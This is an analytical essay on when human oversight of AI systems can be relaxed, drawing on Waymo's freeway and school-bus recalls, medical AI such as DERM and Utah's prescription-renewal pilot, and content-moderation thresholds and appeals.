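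At about the same time, a Waymo in San Francisco caught up with Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it.

The DMV's order barring Waymo from the state's freeways took effect on 11 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. By 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. It has not finished a software fix for this fault,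 so for now it keeps the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the closed-lane incidents.

Eleven incidents in six weeks are hard to judge without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly and how often human drivers end up in closed lanes. At about four million miles a week, the fleet drove some 23 million miles in that time. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, which is only a guess, there was one incident every 210,000 freeway miles.

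The incidents also came in groups, with seven entries on one day in May and three at one closure in November. The cars run much the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Eleven incidents may therefore reflect only a few separate weaknesses, which is encouraging for the engineers, but a road crew could face several cars in a row making the same mistake.

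### School buses, floods and hand signals

Waymo's other recent recalls help distinguish faults exposed by a wider domain from unrelated ones. The fault behind the school-bus recall of December 2025 was mostly unrelated. Waymo's software includes a feature that moves a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, the company changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature predated the release, but the behaviour appeared only with it.

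One case occurred in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles with a better model between 5 and 17 November. The cars continued to drive on the same streets at the same hours.

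The Austin school district had instead asked Waymo to narrow its domain by not operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo refused. The district counted five incidents in November after a software update. Two more followed in January, one after the remote agent's wrong answer and the other involving a bus on a special-needs route.

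In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. It had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

The inquiry does not yet show whether the repair failed or mostly worked, because although a majority of the incidents came after the update, that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet drove roughly two million miles a week, or 18 million miles. After the update, thirty school weeks at four million miles a week would add up to 120 million. The incident rate per mile fell by about 84% if 51% of the incidents came after the update, but rose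 by about 35% if 90% did.

The flood recall of May 2026 is closer to a test of the domain's edge. On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. San Antonio, which Transport Topics identified as the location, was not among the five cities where Waymo offered driverless rides when CBS News reported on the larger California area. Waymo narrowed the domain the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that it changed the "approved scope of operation" for its cars, using weather controls and new maps to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the papers.

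Waymo filed the hand-signal recall on the same day as the closed-lane one. Unlike the closed-lane fault, this one was linked to a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before filing, and did not restrict where the cars could go.

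| Recall | What the cars did | Remedy | Better model or narrower domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped, then drove on too early | Software update | Better model |
| Floods, May 2026 | Detected deep water and drove in slowly | Weather limits and map changes, with a final remedy to follow | Narrower domain |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Entered construction zones | Software update, avoidance of planned closures, more remote help | Both |
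| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes again | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy | Narrower domain |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | Responded wrongly after losing sight of an officer | Software update | Better model |

A company may narrow the domain because a restriction is quicker to apply than a software repair. Waymo could apply the flood limits within hours, whereas the school-bus update took almost three weeks from the decision to the last car. A careful company would restrict the cars first and repair the software later, whether or not the model can do the task. A restriction that stays in place is stronger evidence that the model can't. Waymo used software alone to fix an earlier fault, in which cars could hit chains and gates across a road, and NHTSA lists all 1,212 affected systems as repaired by the end of 2024. The freeway problem has now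 lasted through two rounds of restrictions and at least two software updates.

### Evidence from new cities

Waymo's growth is the best evidence that its software transfers to new places. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company now operates in 15 cities, three times as many as in the CBS News report. Growing this fast would be difficult if the model had to learn each city almost from scratch.

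Companies prepare a driverless service before it enters a city, however. Paoletto describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. California adds its own requirements, including a structured safety case for the hardware, software and operations (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). In the year to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, slightly more than half of them with a person ready to take over, according to the California State Assembly. That total covers all companies and probably includes some tests of new software on familiar streets.

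How much this preparation weakens the evidence for transfer depends on how long it lasts and what the company does with the results. A few weeks of checking that the cars drive well would weaken it little, but after months of mapping every lane and retraining on local mistakes, the cars would no longer be in an unfamiliar city when passenger service began.

The 50,000 miles that California requires in each phase of testing can reveal awkward behaviour, but not much about crashes. The human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A fleet with several times that rate could easily finish a phase without an injury crash.

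Crash rates after service opens in a city are more useful, but Waymo's published comparison covers only five of the 15 cities. In Atlanta, the newest of the five, the record was as good as it was overall. The insurers' study found no improvement in Austin, though the mileage there was low.

It is too early to know whether Waymo's crash rate is higher in its newest cities. Its overall rate is about 0.66 injury crashes per million miles. If the true rate in a new city were twice that, an observer would need about 17 million miles of driving there to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A city with an average share of the fleet's mileage, about 270,000 miles a week, would take more than a year to reach that total. Even a doubled rate would be well below the human benchmark, so passengers might have little reason to worry, but it would matter more to someone who wants to know whether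 the model performs well in unfamiliar places.

News reports of odd behaviour arrive much sooner. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for. But the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so reported glitches would have roughly doubled even if the cars had become no worse. Glitches would be evidence against transfer only if they rose faster than mileage, or were more common per mile in the new cities than in the old ones.

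### Exposed weaknesses or ordinary repairs

The flood and freeway cases are the strongest support for the avoidance reading. Waymo traced the school-bus behaviour to one software release, but its flood and freeway-construction recalls cover systems dating back to March 2022. Those weaknesses had therefore probably existed for years. They did little harm because the cars rarely met a flooded high-speed road or a closed freeway lane, and a good record on city streets did not reveal them.

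The freeway repairs also carried over poorly. Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles before it took the public onto freeways, and cones are common on city streets, yet its cars still misread cones on the freeway in May. They drove into closed lanes again in the autumn, after an update meant to prevent it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan compares this with first encountering a traffic break, when patrol cars swerved ahead with their lights on. Nobody had explained the maneuver to Hogan, but it seemed obvious to slow down and stay behind them. Hogan expects robotaxis to learn such responses one at a time, "recall by recall", which is close to Brooks's long tail.

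Defenders of Waymo can reply that this is how engineering normally works. New products have faults, and the company found these, reported them and withdrew the cars before anybody was hurt on a freeway. The school-bus update began to reach cars about six weeks after the first known event. Human drivers can't learn from one another's mistakes in this way, so a fleet could keep developing new faults and still become safer every year.

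The absence of freeway collisions is weaker evidence than it sounds. The recall papers and press reports describe 24 freeway incidents in 2026, not counting the traffic break. Even if each had an independent 12% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The incidents were not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. A freeway collision also would not have affected the headline comparison with human drivers, because that comparison excludes freeways.

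In a letter to developers, NHTSA rejected one version of the defence, that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, and described failure to respond properly at them as a "functional insufficiency". This seems right for roadworks too. A company can reasonably say that it did not foresee a particular layout of cones. But even if overnight lane closures are rare per mile, a company that plans to drive on freeways knows that its cars will meet many of them.

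Still, several of the faults fit neither reading neatly, because the car detected the important thing and then made the wrong choice. It detected the flood and drove in, or it stopped for the bus and then decided that it was in the way. Waymo's account of the construction zones also allows for this kind of error, since the software may have given too much weight to other hazards. The cars seem good at not hitting things, even on unfamiliar roads, and much worse at working out what a temporary arrangement requires. The robustness reading looks fairly strong for the first skill, and the avoidance reading looks stronger for the second.

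### Observations that would separate the two

Entries per closure would be a better measure than entries per mile. If Waymo's cars had been entering one in every 500 closures they encountered, and after an update they encountered 1,500 closures without entering any, we could be about 95% confident that the rate had fallen. This holds only if Waymo had not used those closures to train or test the update, and if several cars passing the same cones on one night count as a single case.

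A second test is whether repairs carry over to related problems. Waymo could train its software on lanes closed with cones, then check in simulation whether the cars also respond better to flares, a lorry with a flashing arrow, or a patrol car parked across a lane. If they improve on all of these, the faults are ordinary and should become fewer. If they improve only on cones, each new kind of closure will probably need its own recall.

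In a new city, the month-by-month pattern of errors matters more than the yearly total. One city might have ten serious driving errors in the first month and two in each month after that, while another has two or three every month. Both would have about 32 errors in the first year, but the first pattern suggests that the cars learned the city after they arrived, and the second suggests that they could already cope with it. We would need to know how much mapping and supervised driving came before the first month to interpret either pattern.

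Waymo now has specialists behind the wheel on freeways, and their takeovers could provide the missing evidence about what the software would do alone. Waymo could simulate what the car would have done in the seconds after each takeover if the specialist had not intervened, as it did for its 2019 driving in Phoenix, and publish how often the car would have entered a closed lane. This would reveal the software's errors without putting road workers at risk.

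California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo could achieve a clean record by teaching the cars to recognise road closures, or by obtaining the road crews' schedules and routing the cars around the closures. Either would benefit road workers, but only the first would show that the model had improved. The state's DMV could distinguish the two by asking how many closures the cars drove past correctly on their own, how many they avoided because of the schedules, and how many they passed with a remote agent's help.

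## Whether clinicians' checks on medical AI can be withdrawn

Health authorities decide when an AI system may work without a clinician checking each result, much as California has to decide when Waymo's cars may return to freeways without a specialist behind the wheel. Health authorities usually have better evidence, because hospitals can run silent trials and diseases that the model missed are often discovered later. Some authorities have also set out in advance how the checks should be relaxed.

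### The approved use of an eye-screening system

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

The authorisation limits the system's operating domain to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, and to a single model of camera. The FDA advised against using the system on people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or a history of surgery, laser treatment or injections in the eye. It also excluded pregnant women, because the disease can progress very quickly in pregnancy. These rules exclude many patients whose eye images would be unusual inputs for the model, and some for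 whom a wrong answer would do the most harm.

As a further limit, the software checks the quality of the photographs during the visit. If they are not good enough, it abstains from giving a result, and staff must take new ones or refer the patient to an eye specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten American primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. It could give a result for 96.1% of participants, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

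*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the introduction of Google's eye-screening system at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%. After a rejection, a patient with nothing wrong could be sent to a specialist at another hospital. The model might have read many of the rejected images correctly, but the system's quality threshold was higher than the clinics could easily meet.

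Although the system rejected some images, it could read good ones well. In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, it detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022). Clinicians' sign-off therefore seems unnecessary for many ordinary screening images, but the clinic still needs a specialist for patients whom the system cannot assess or should not be used to screen.

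### DERM and the second read

Hospitals in England can use DERM, a skin-cancer system made by Skin Analytics, with or without a clinician checking its reassuring results. After a GP makes an urgent referral, staff photograph the mole or patch with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then classifies it as one of seven types, from melanoma to benign. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM picks the most serious one, according to NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use.

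A dermatologist reviews every case that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. In autonomous use, a patient whose lesion it labels benign leaves the urgent cancer pathway without this review. With a "second read", a clinician also reviews the cases labelled benign and decides whether the patient needs further assessment. Dropping the second read therefore removes the check on false reassurance but keeps the check on false alarms.

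DERM covers only some skin lesions. It is for adults, and GPs may still send people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer straight to a face-to-face appointment. Phillips and colleagues (2019), who tested an early version on melanoma, excluded lesions under nails, in hair and on the genitals, as well as lesions that doctors had already biopsied or that had visible scars or tattoos. Such lesions may be hard to photograph, or the photographs may contain patterns unrelated to cancer. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) asks hospitals to count ineligible lesions and record why they are ineligible, which would show what share of lesions the model never receives.

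NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while its manufacturer gathers more evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read. A site can move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence in implementation practices". NHS England does not specify a number of cases or a maximum error rate for this, though NICE suggests that dermatologists could agree on a number of cases in advance.

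A numerical test at each hospital would be unlikely to give a clear result, because each would see too few cancers. About 6% of urgent referrals are skin cancer, so 500 referrals would include about 30 cancers. A system that misses 4% of cancers would miss about one of them, and there is a 29% chance that it would miss none. The trial period is much better at revealing blurred photographs, staff who choose the wrong lesions, and results that never reach the GP. A hospital that drops the second read mostly relies on national evidence about accuracy and on its own evidence that staff use the system properly.

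For patients with black or brown skin, the second read stays for all three years. NHS England says that DERM has performed similarly in these patients so far, but they have fewer skin cancers and make up fewer of the cases. If DERM detected all of the first 30 cancers in these patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 4% would take about 75 cancers without a miss. If one in 100 of these patients' referrals were a cancer, which is only a guess, that would mean about 7,500 referrals.

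This is a sensible way to withdraw a check, because it separates patients for whom there is good evidence from those for whom there is not. The second read also helps to supply the missing evidence, if hospitals record what DERM would have decided. However, the dermatologist usually sees the same photograph as the model. If a cancer looks harmless in the photograph, both may miss it, and their agreement would count in DERM's favour.

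### Finding the cancers that DERM sends home

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports on the use of DERM at two NHS hospitals between July 2021 and October 2022. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, DERM detected 96.0% to 99.5% of all cancers and 95.0% to 100% of melanomas, depending on the hospital and the software version. It identified 15% to 31% of cases as suitable for discharge.

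DERM therefore missed between 0.5% and 4% of cancers. Suppose 10,000 people have urgent referrals, 600 have cancer, and DERM discharges 3,000. It would send home between 3 and 24 people with cancer, or between one in 1,000 and one in 125 of those it discharged. Dermatologists miss cancers too, and NICE thinks DERM may be about as accurate as they are. But a patient discharged with cancer may wait longer for anyone to notice the mistake.

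Patients are the main safeguard at that point. DERM's result comes with advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes. Patients on NICE's committee worried that people might not trust a result from AI alone and would go back to their GP. That would add to GPs' work, although some of those visits might reveal a missed cancer. A patient who trusts the result completely may be slower to return.

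Skin Analytics also offers hospitals a discount of about £2.30 per referral for sharing biopsy results. But the selective labels problem arises here too, because doctors rarely biopsy lesions they believe are benign, so most of these results concern lesions that DERM did not discharge.

A random audit, which worked well in the earlier example of models A and B, is less useful here because missed cancers are so rare. If a dermatologist re-examined 60 of the 3,000 discharged patients, the audit would find fewer than one missed cancer on average. Matching every discharged patient against the national cancer registry, which NICE suggests as a data source, would work better. The researchers would have to wait a year or more for cancers to appear, and slow-growing ones could take longer. They would also have to check that the cancer was in the same lesion, since someone with a harmless mole on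 the arm may later develop melanoma on the back.

The cost of the check gives hospitals a reason to drop it. A DERM assessment costs £30, and a second read by the company's own dermatologist adds £17. Dermatologists are also in short supply, so having them confirm every benign result would leave them less time for patients with painful conditions such as severe psoriasis.

### Utah's prescription pilot

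In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI products. Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system also checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions.

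The domain is a list of about 190 common drugs. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a common diabetes drug for which the memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant.

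Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires doctors to review prescriptions for "the first 250 patients processed through the system" before the system may act alone. It sets no minimum for any drug or drug class. *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, from the law firm Hooper Lundy, incorrectly says that doctors must review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

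That makes the test much smaller. The list divides the drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would total at least 2,250. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, doctors would do fewer than 1.4 reviews per drug on average. Most of those reviews would probably involve a few common drugs, such as those for blood pressure and cholesterol, so doctors might never check a decision about some of the others.

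Utah's agreement with Doctronic reduces physician review of AI prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards, when the patient may already have the pills. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which conflicts with the signed text, though the state's AI policy office can amend the plan in writing.

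Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase had a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After another 1,000 patients without one, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. If the system then handled 5,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, it would make five dangerous decisions a month, but the random sample would include one only every two to four months. Complaints and reports from pharmacists, who can send any renewal to a physician, would have to reveal most of the rest.

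### What 91% agreement measures

Utah published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Per 1,000 requests, the figures come to:

| AI's decision | Physician's judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed | 65 |
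| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. The escalations they considered unnecessary take time but are fairly safe. The state said in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that it was not "rushing" to reduce them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would raise coverage, but the 91% figure would no longer describe the system, because the added renewals would be cases that it now escalates as doubtful.

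The state also reports a higher figure of 97% for renewals in which at least one physician found the AI's decision appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the score. The second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of these disputed cases. If the objections had been random differences between doctors, we would expect about 91%, so the first physicians seem to have picked out cases that really were more doubtful.

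The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a good standard because medicine often has no single right answer. A fair test would also have the second physician review a random share of the accepted renewals without knowing what the first physician decided.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. A record of dispensed drugs doesn't include blood tests, a hospital discharge note or a new diagnosis. If a patient doesn't mention that she has recently become pregnant, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug that could harm the baby. Their agreement shows that the AI and the physician draw similar conclusions from the same facts, but those facts may be incomplete.

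Utah's office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record. It recommended a softer rule under which Doctronic encourages patients to connect their records or have a free video appointment, and asks for a reason if they decline. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the service might help most. The office also argues that busy clinics often approve renewals without much individual review. This comparison is fair, but the office admits that a full medical history matters most for long-term conditions.

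Doctronic had limited evidence before the launch. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases and had matching treatment plans in 99.2%. Diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use the end of a prescription to see the patient and check for other problems. A count of correct renewals would not include problems that went unnoticed because the doctor did not see the patient.

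The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in a letter of 20 April, arguing that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The state refused the next day. Its main reason, given in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), was that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to find out whether physicians can stop reviewing every refill. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

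The record so far is encouraging but limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and the cases of disagreement carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians approved every renewal in that period, so the lack of reported incidents reflects their work as well as the AI's. The office has since begun an independent evaluation.

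People have also narrowed the domain during the pilot. In May the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and asking patients on blood thinners screening questions about bleeding. According to the later slides, one drug has been removed.

Doctronic hopes to add drugs, including some for diabetes, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Fierce Healthcare found it still in the first phase after seven months. Utah has also approved other pilots, including one from Legion Health that also covers only renewals, but the Utah Department of Commerce counts its first 250 reviews by request instead of by patient. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state went further in October and let Nolla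 Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had warned of such "scope creep" in March, saying that once people accept a system, its maker may be able to change it with less scrutiny than it first received. Separate pilots reduce that risk if each has to produce its own evidence, because a good record in renewing blood pressure pills would show little about how well an AI diagnoses a rash.

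### The Swedish mammography trial

Large randomised trials can give much stronger evidence than agreement rates, but what they show depends on what they compare. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to that standard or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk ones.

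Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. To find missed cancers, the researchers followed the women until the next screening round and counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in between. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, though the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

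This is excellent evidence that a hospital can remove one of two human readers from most scans if it adds this software. But the trial tested the software only alongside radiologists, who still read every mammogram in the AI group. The gain could have come from the software's marks, from giving high-risk scans more attention, or from both. Radiologists may have corrected many of the software's errors or hardly any. Patients would fare the same either way, but a hospital that wanted to remove the last reader would need to know which was true.

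A different Swedish study came closer to separating them. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system each assess the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. This process found 269 cancers. The AI alone would have missed 23 of them, and the two radiologists without the AI would have missed 19.

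The AI was nearly as good as two radiologists at choosing which scans deserved a closer look. Radiologists still decided what to do about the scans it flagged, and the count of cancers found at screening leaves out those that the AI and both radiologists missed. But the result supports the same arrangement as DERM's, in which a machine clears the ordinary cases and people examine the suspicious ones. It also supports keeping a human reader if the hospital can afford one, because the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers.

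### Whether clinicians catch the model's errors

A second reader adds little protection if they accept what the model suggests. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

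This was a laboratory exercise with no patients at risk, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be. Rarer errors might make radiologists trust the system more, as seems to happen with safety drivers. The experiment still shows that a wrong suggestion can lead skilled people to misjudge a case they would probably have got right on their own.

Showing clinicians what a model based its output on may not keep them from being misled by its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. A deliberately biased model reduced this by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray it had used did not significantly help.

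Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. As with Waymo's remote agents, a human check may therefore add errors when the model is strong. To find out whether it does, a hospital would need data on the accuracy of the model alone and of clinicians using the model.

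NICE suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM over time as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. With many products, disagreement might also fall because the model had improved, but DERM's algorithm does not update itself. If disagreement fell while the software version, the patients and the photographs stayed much the same, a likely explanation would be that clinicians were deferring to DERM more, though they might also have learned from it.

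A hospital could test this more directly by asking clinicians to record their own judgment on a random share of cases before they see the model's. Doctronic could do the same in its first phase with modest extra work, since physicians already review every case. Some of the 91% agreement may be deference if the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. An equally high rate of agreement without seeing it would be much better evidence for letting the AI work alone.

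This kind of test is easiest to run early, while clinicians still do the task regularly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that suspends a faulty model may have to rely on doctors who have become worse at the task.

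## How content moderation relies on escalation to people

A hospital can keep unusual patients away from its screening system by limiting who is eligible, but a social network cannot restrict posts in the same way, because its users decide what to write and some of them study the filter to find out what it misses. Content moderation therefore depends more than driving or medicine on passing doubtful cases to people and retraining the filter on their decisions. Platforms have cut the number of these reviewers twice, suddenly in 2020 and more gradually since 2025, which provides some evidence of how the filters perform with fewer people.

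### From a score to a decision

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook moderates posts. Software first compares a post with a list of known violations and usually removes it if it is an exact or near copy. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, then gives the post the kind of score described earlier. If the score is high enough, Facebook removes the post or shows it to fewer people.

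Doubtful posts can go to human reviewers, along with posts that users have reported. Software ranks these posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A doubtful post with a small audience may therefore wait a long time for review.

The reviewer decides and records which rule the post broke, and engineers use these labels to retrain the classifier. Before a new classifier can remove anything, Meta has reviewers check its classifications of current posts.

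The labels have the same problem as the loan data described earlier, because people mostly label posts that the classifier suspected or a user reported. Retraining on them therefore does little to help the classifier detect new insults that get low scores. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, which could catch such insults if the samples include posts that the software left up.

### One classifier, three records

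Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 posts, of which 5,810 break a rule.

| Score | Posts | Posts that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 6,000 | 1,800 |
| Below 0.3 | 90,000 | 450 |

The platform can move both the lower threshold, for review, and the upper one, for automatic removal. For simplicity, the example assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

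| Lower and upper threshold | Posts for reviewers | Automated share of removals | Automated removals that are wrong | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.95 | 8,000 | 37% | 2% | 450 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 6,000 | 69% | 11% | 450 |
| 0.8 and 0.95 | 2,000 | 56% | 2% | 2,250 |

Lowering the upper threshold makes the classifier look much less accurate, although the classifier itself is the same. Raising the lower threshold is harder to notice because the error rate for removals stays at 2%. It cuts the reviewers' work by three quarters, but five times as many violations stay online. The selective risk, which also counts posts that the software wrongly leaves up, rises from 0.5% to 2.3%.

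### Why unfamiliar posts keep arriving

Someone whose advert for illegal drugs is removed can change a word and try again within minutes, learning a little about the filter each time. Self-driving cars don't face roads that adapt to them in this way. Slang, code words and the meanings of emoji also change over time and differ between regions. News changes what people post too. A war can fill a network with violent images that some users post as evidence and others as celebration.

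The right answer for the same post can also change when the company changes its rules. For example, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, when the content comes with signs of a threat. After a rule change, some of the old labels used to train the classifier are wrong.

A platform can narrow what its moderation software acts on, even though it can't draw a geofence around posts. In January 2025, Meta began to focus its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations. This prevents some wrongful removals, but users still see the violations that the software no longer looks for.

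### Removals and appeals in Europe

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Almost half of the removed items were spam. Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%, and it varies greatly from rule to rule.

| Rule | Items removed | Removed automatically | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
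| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

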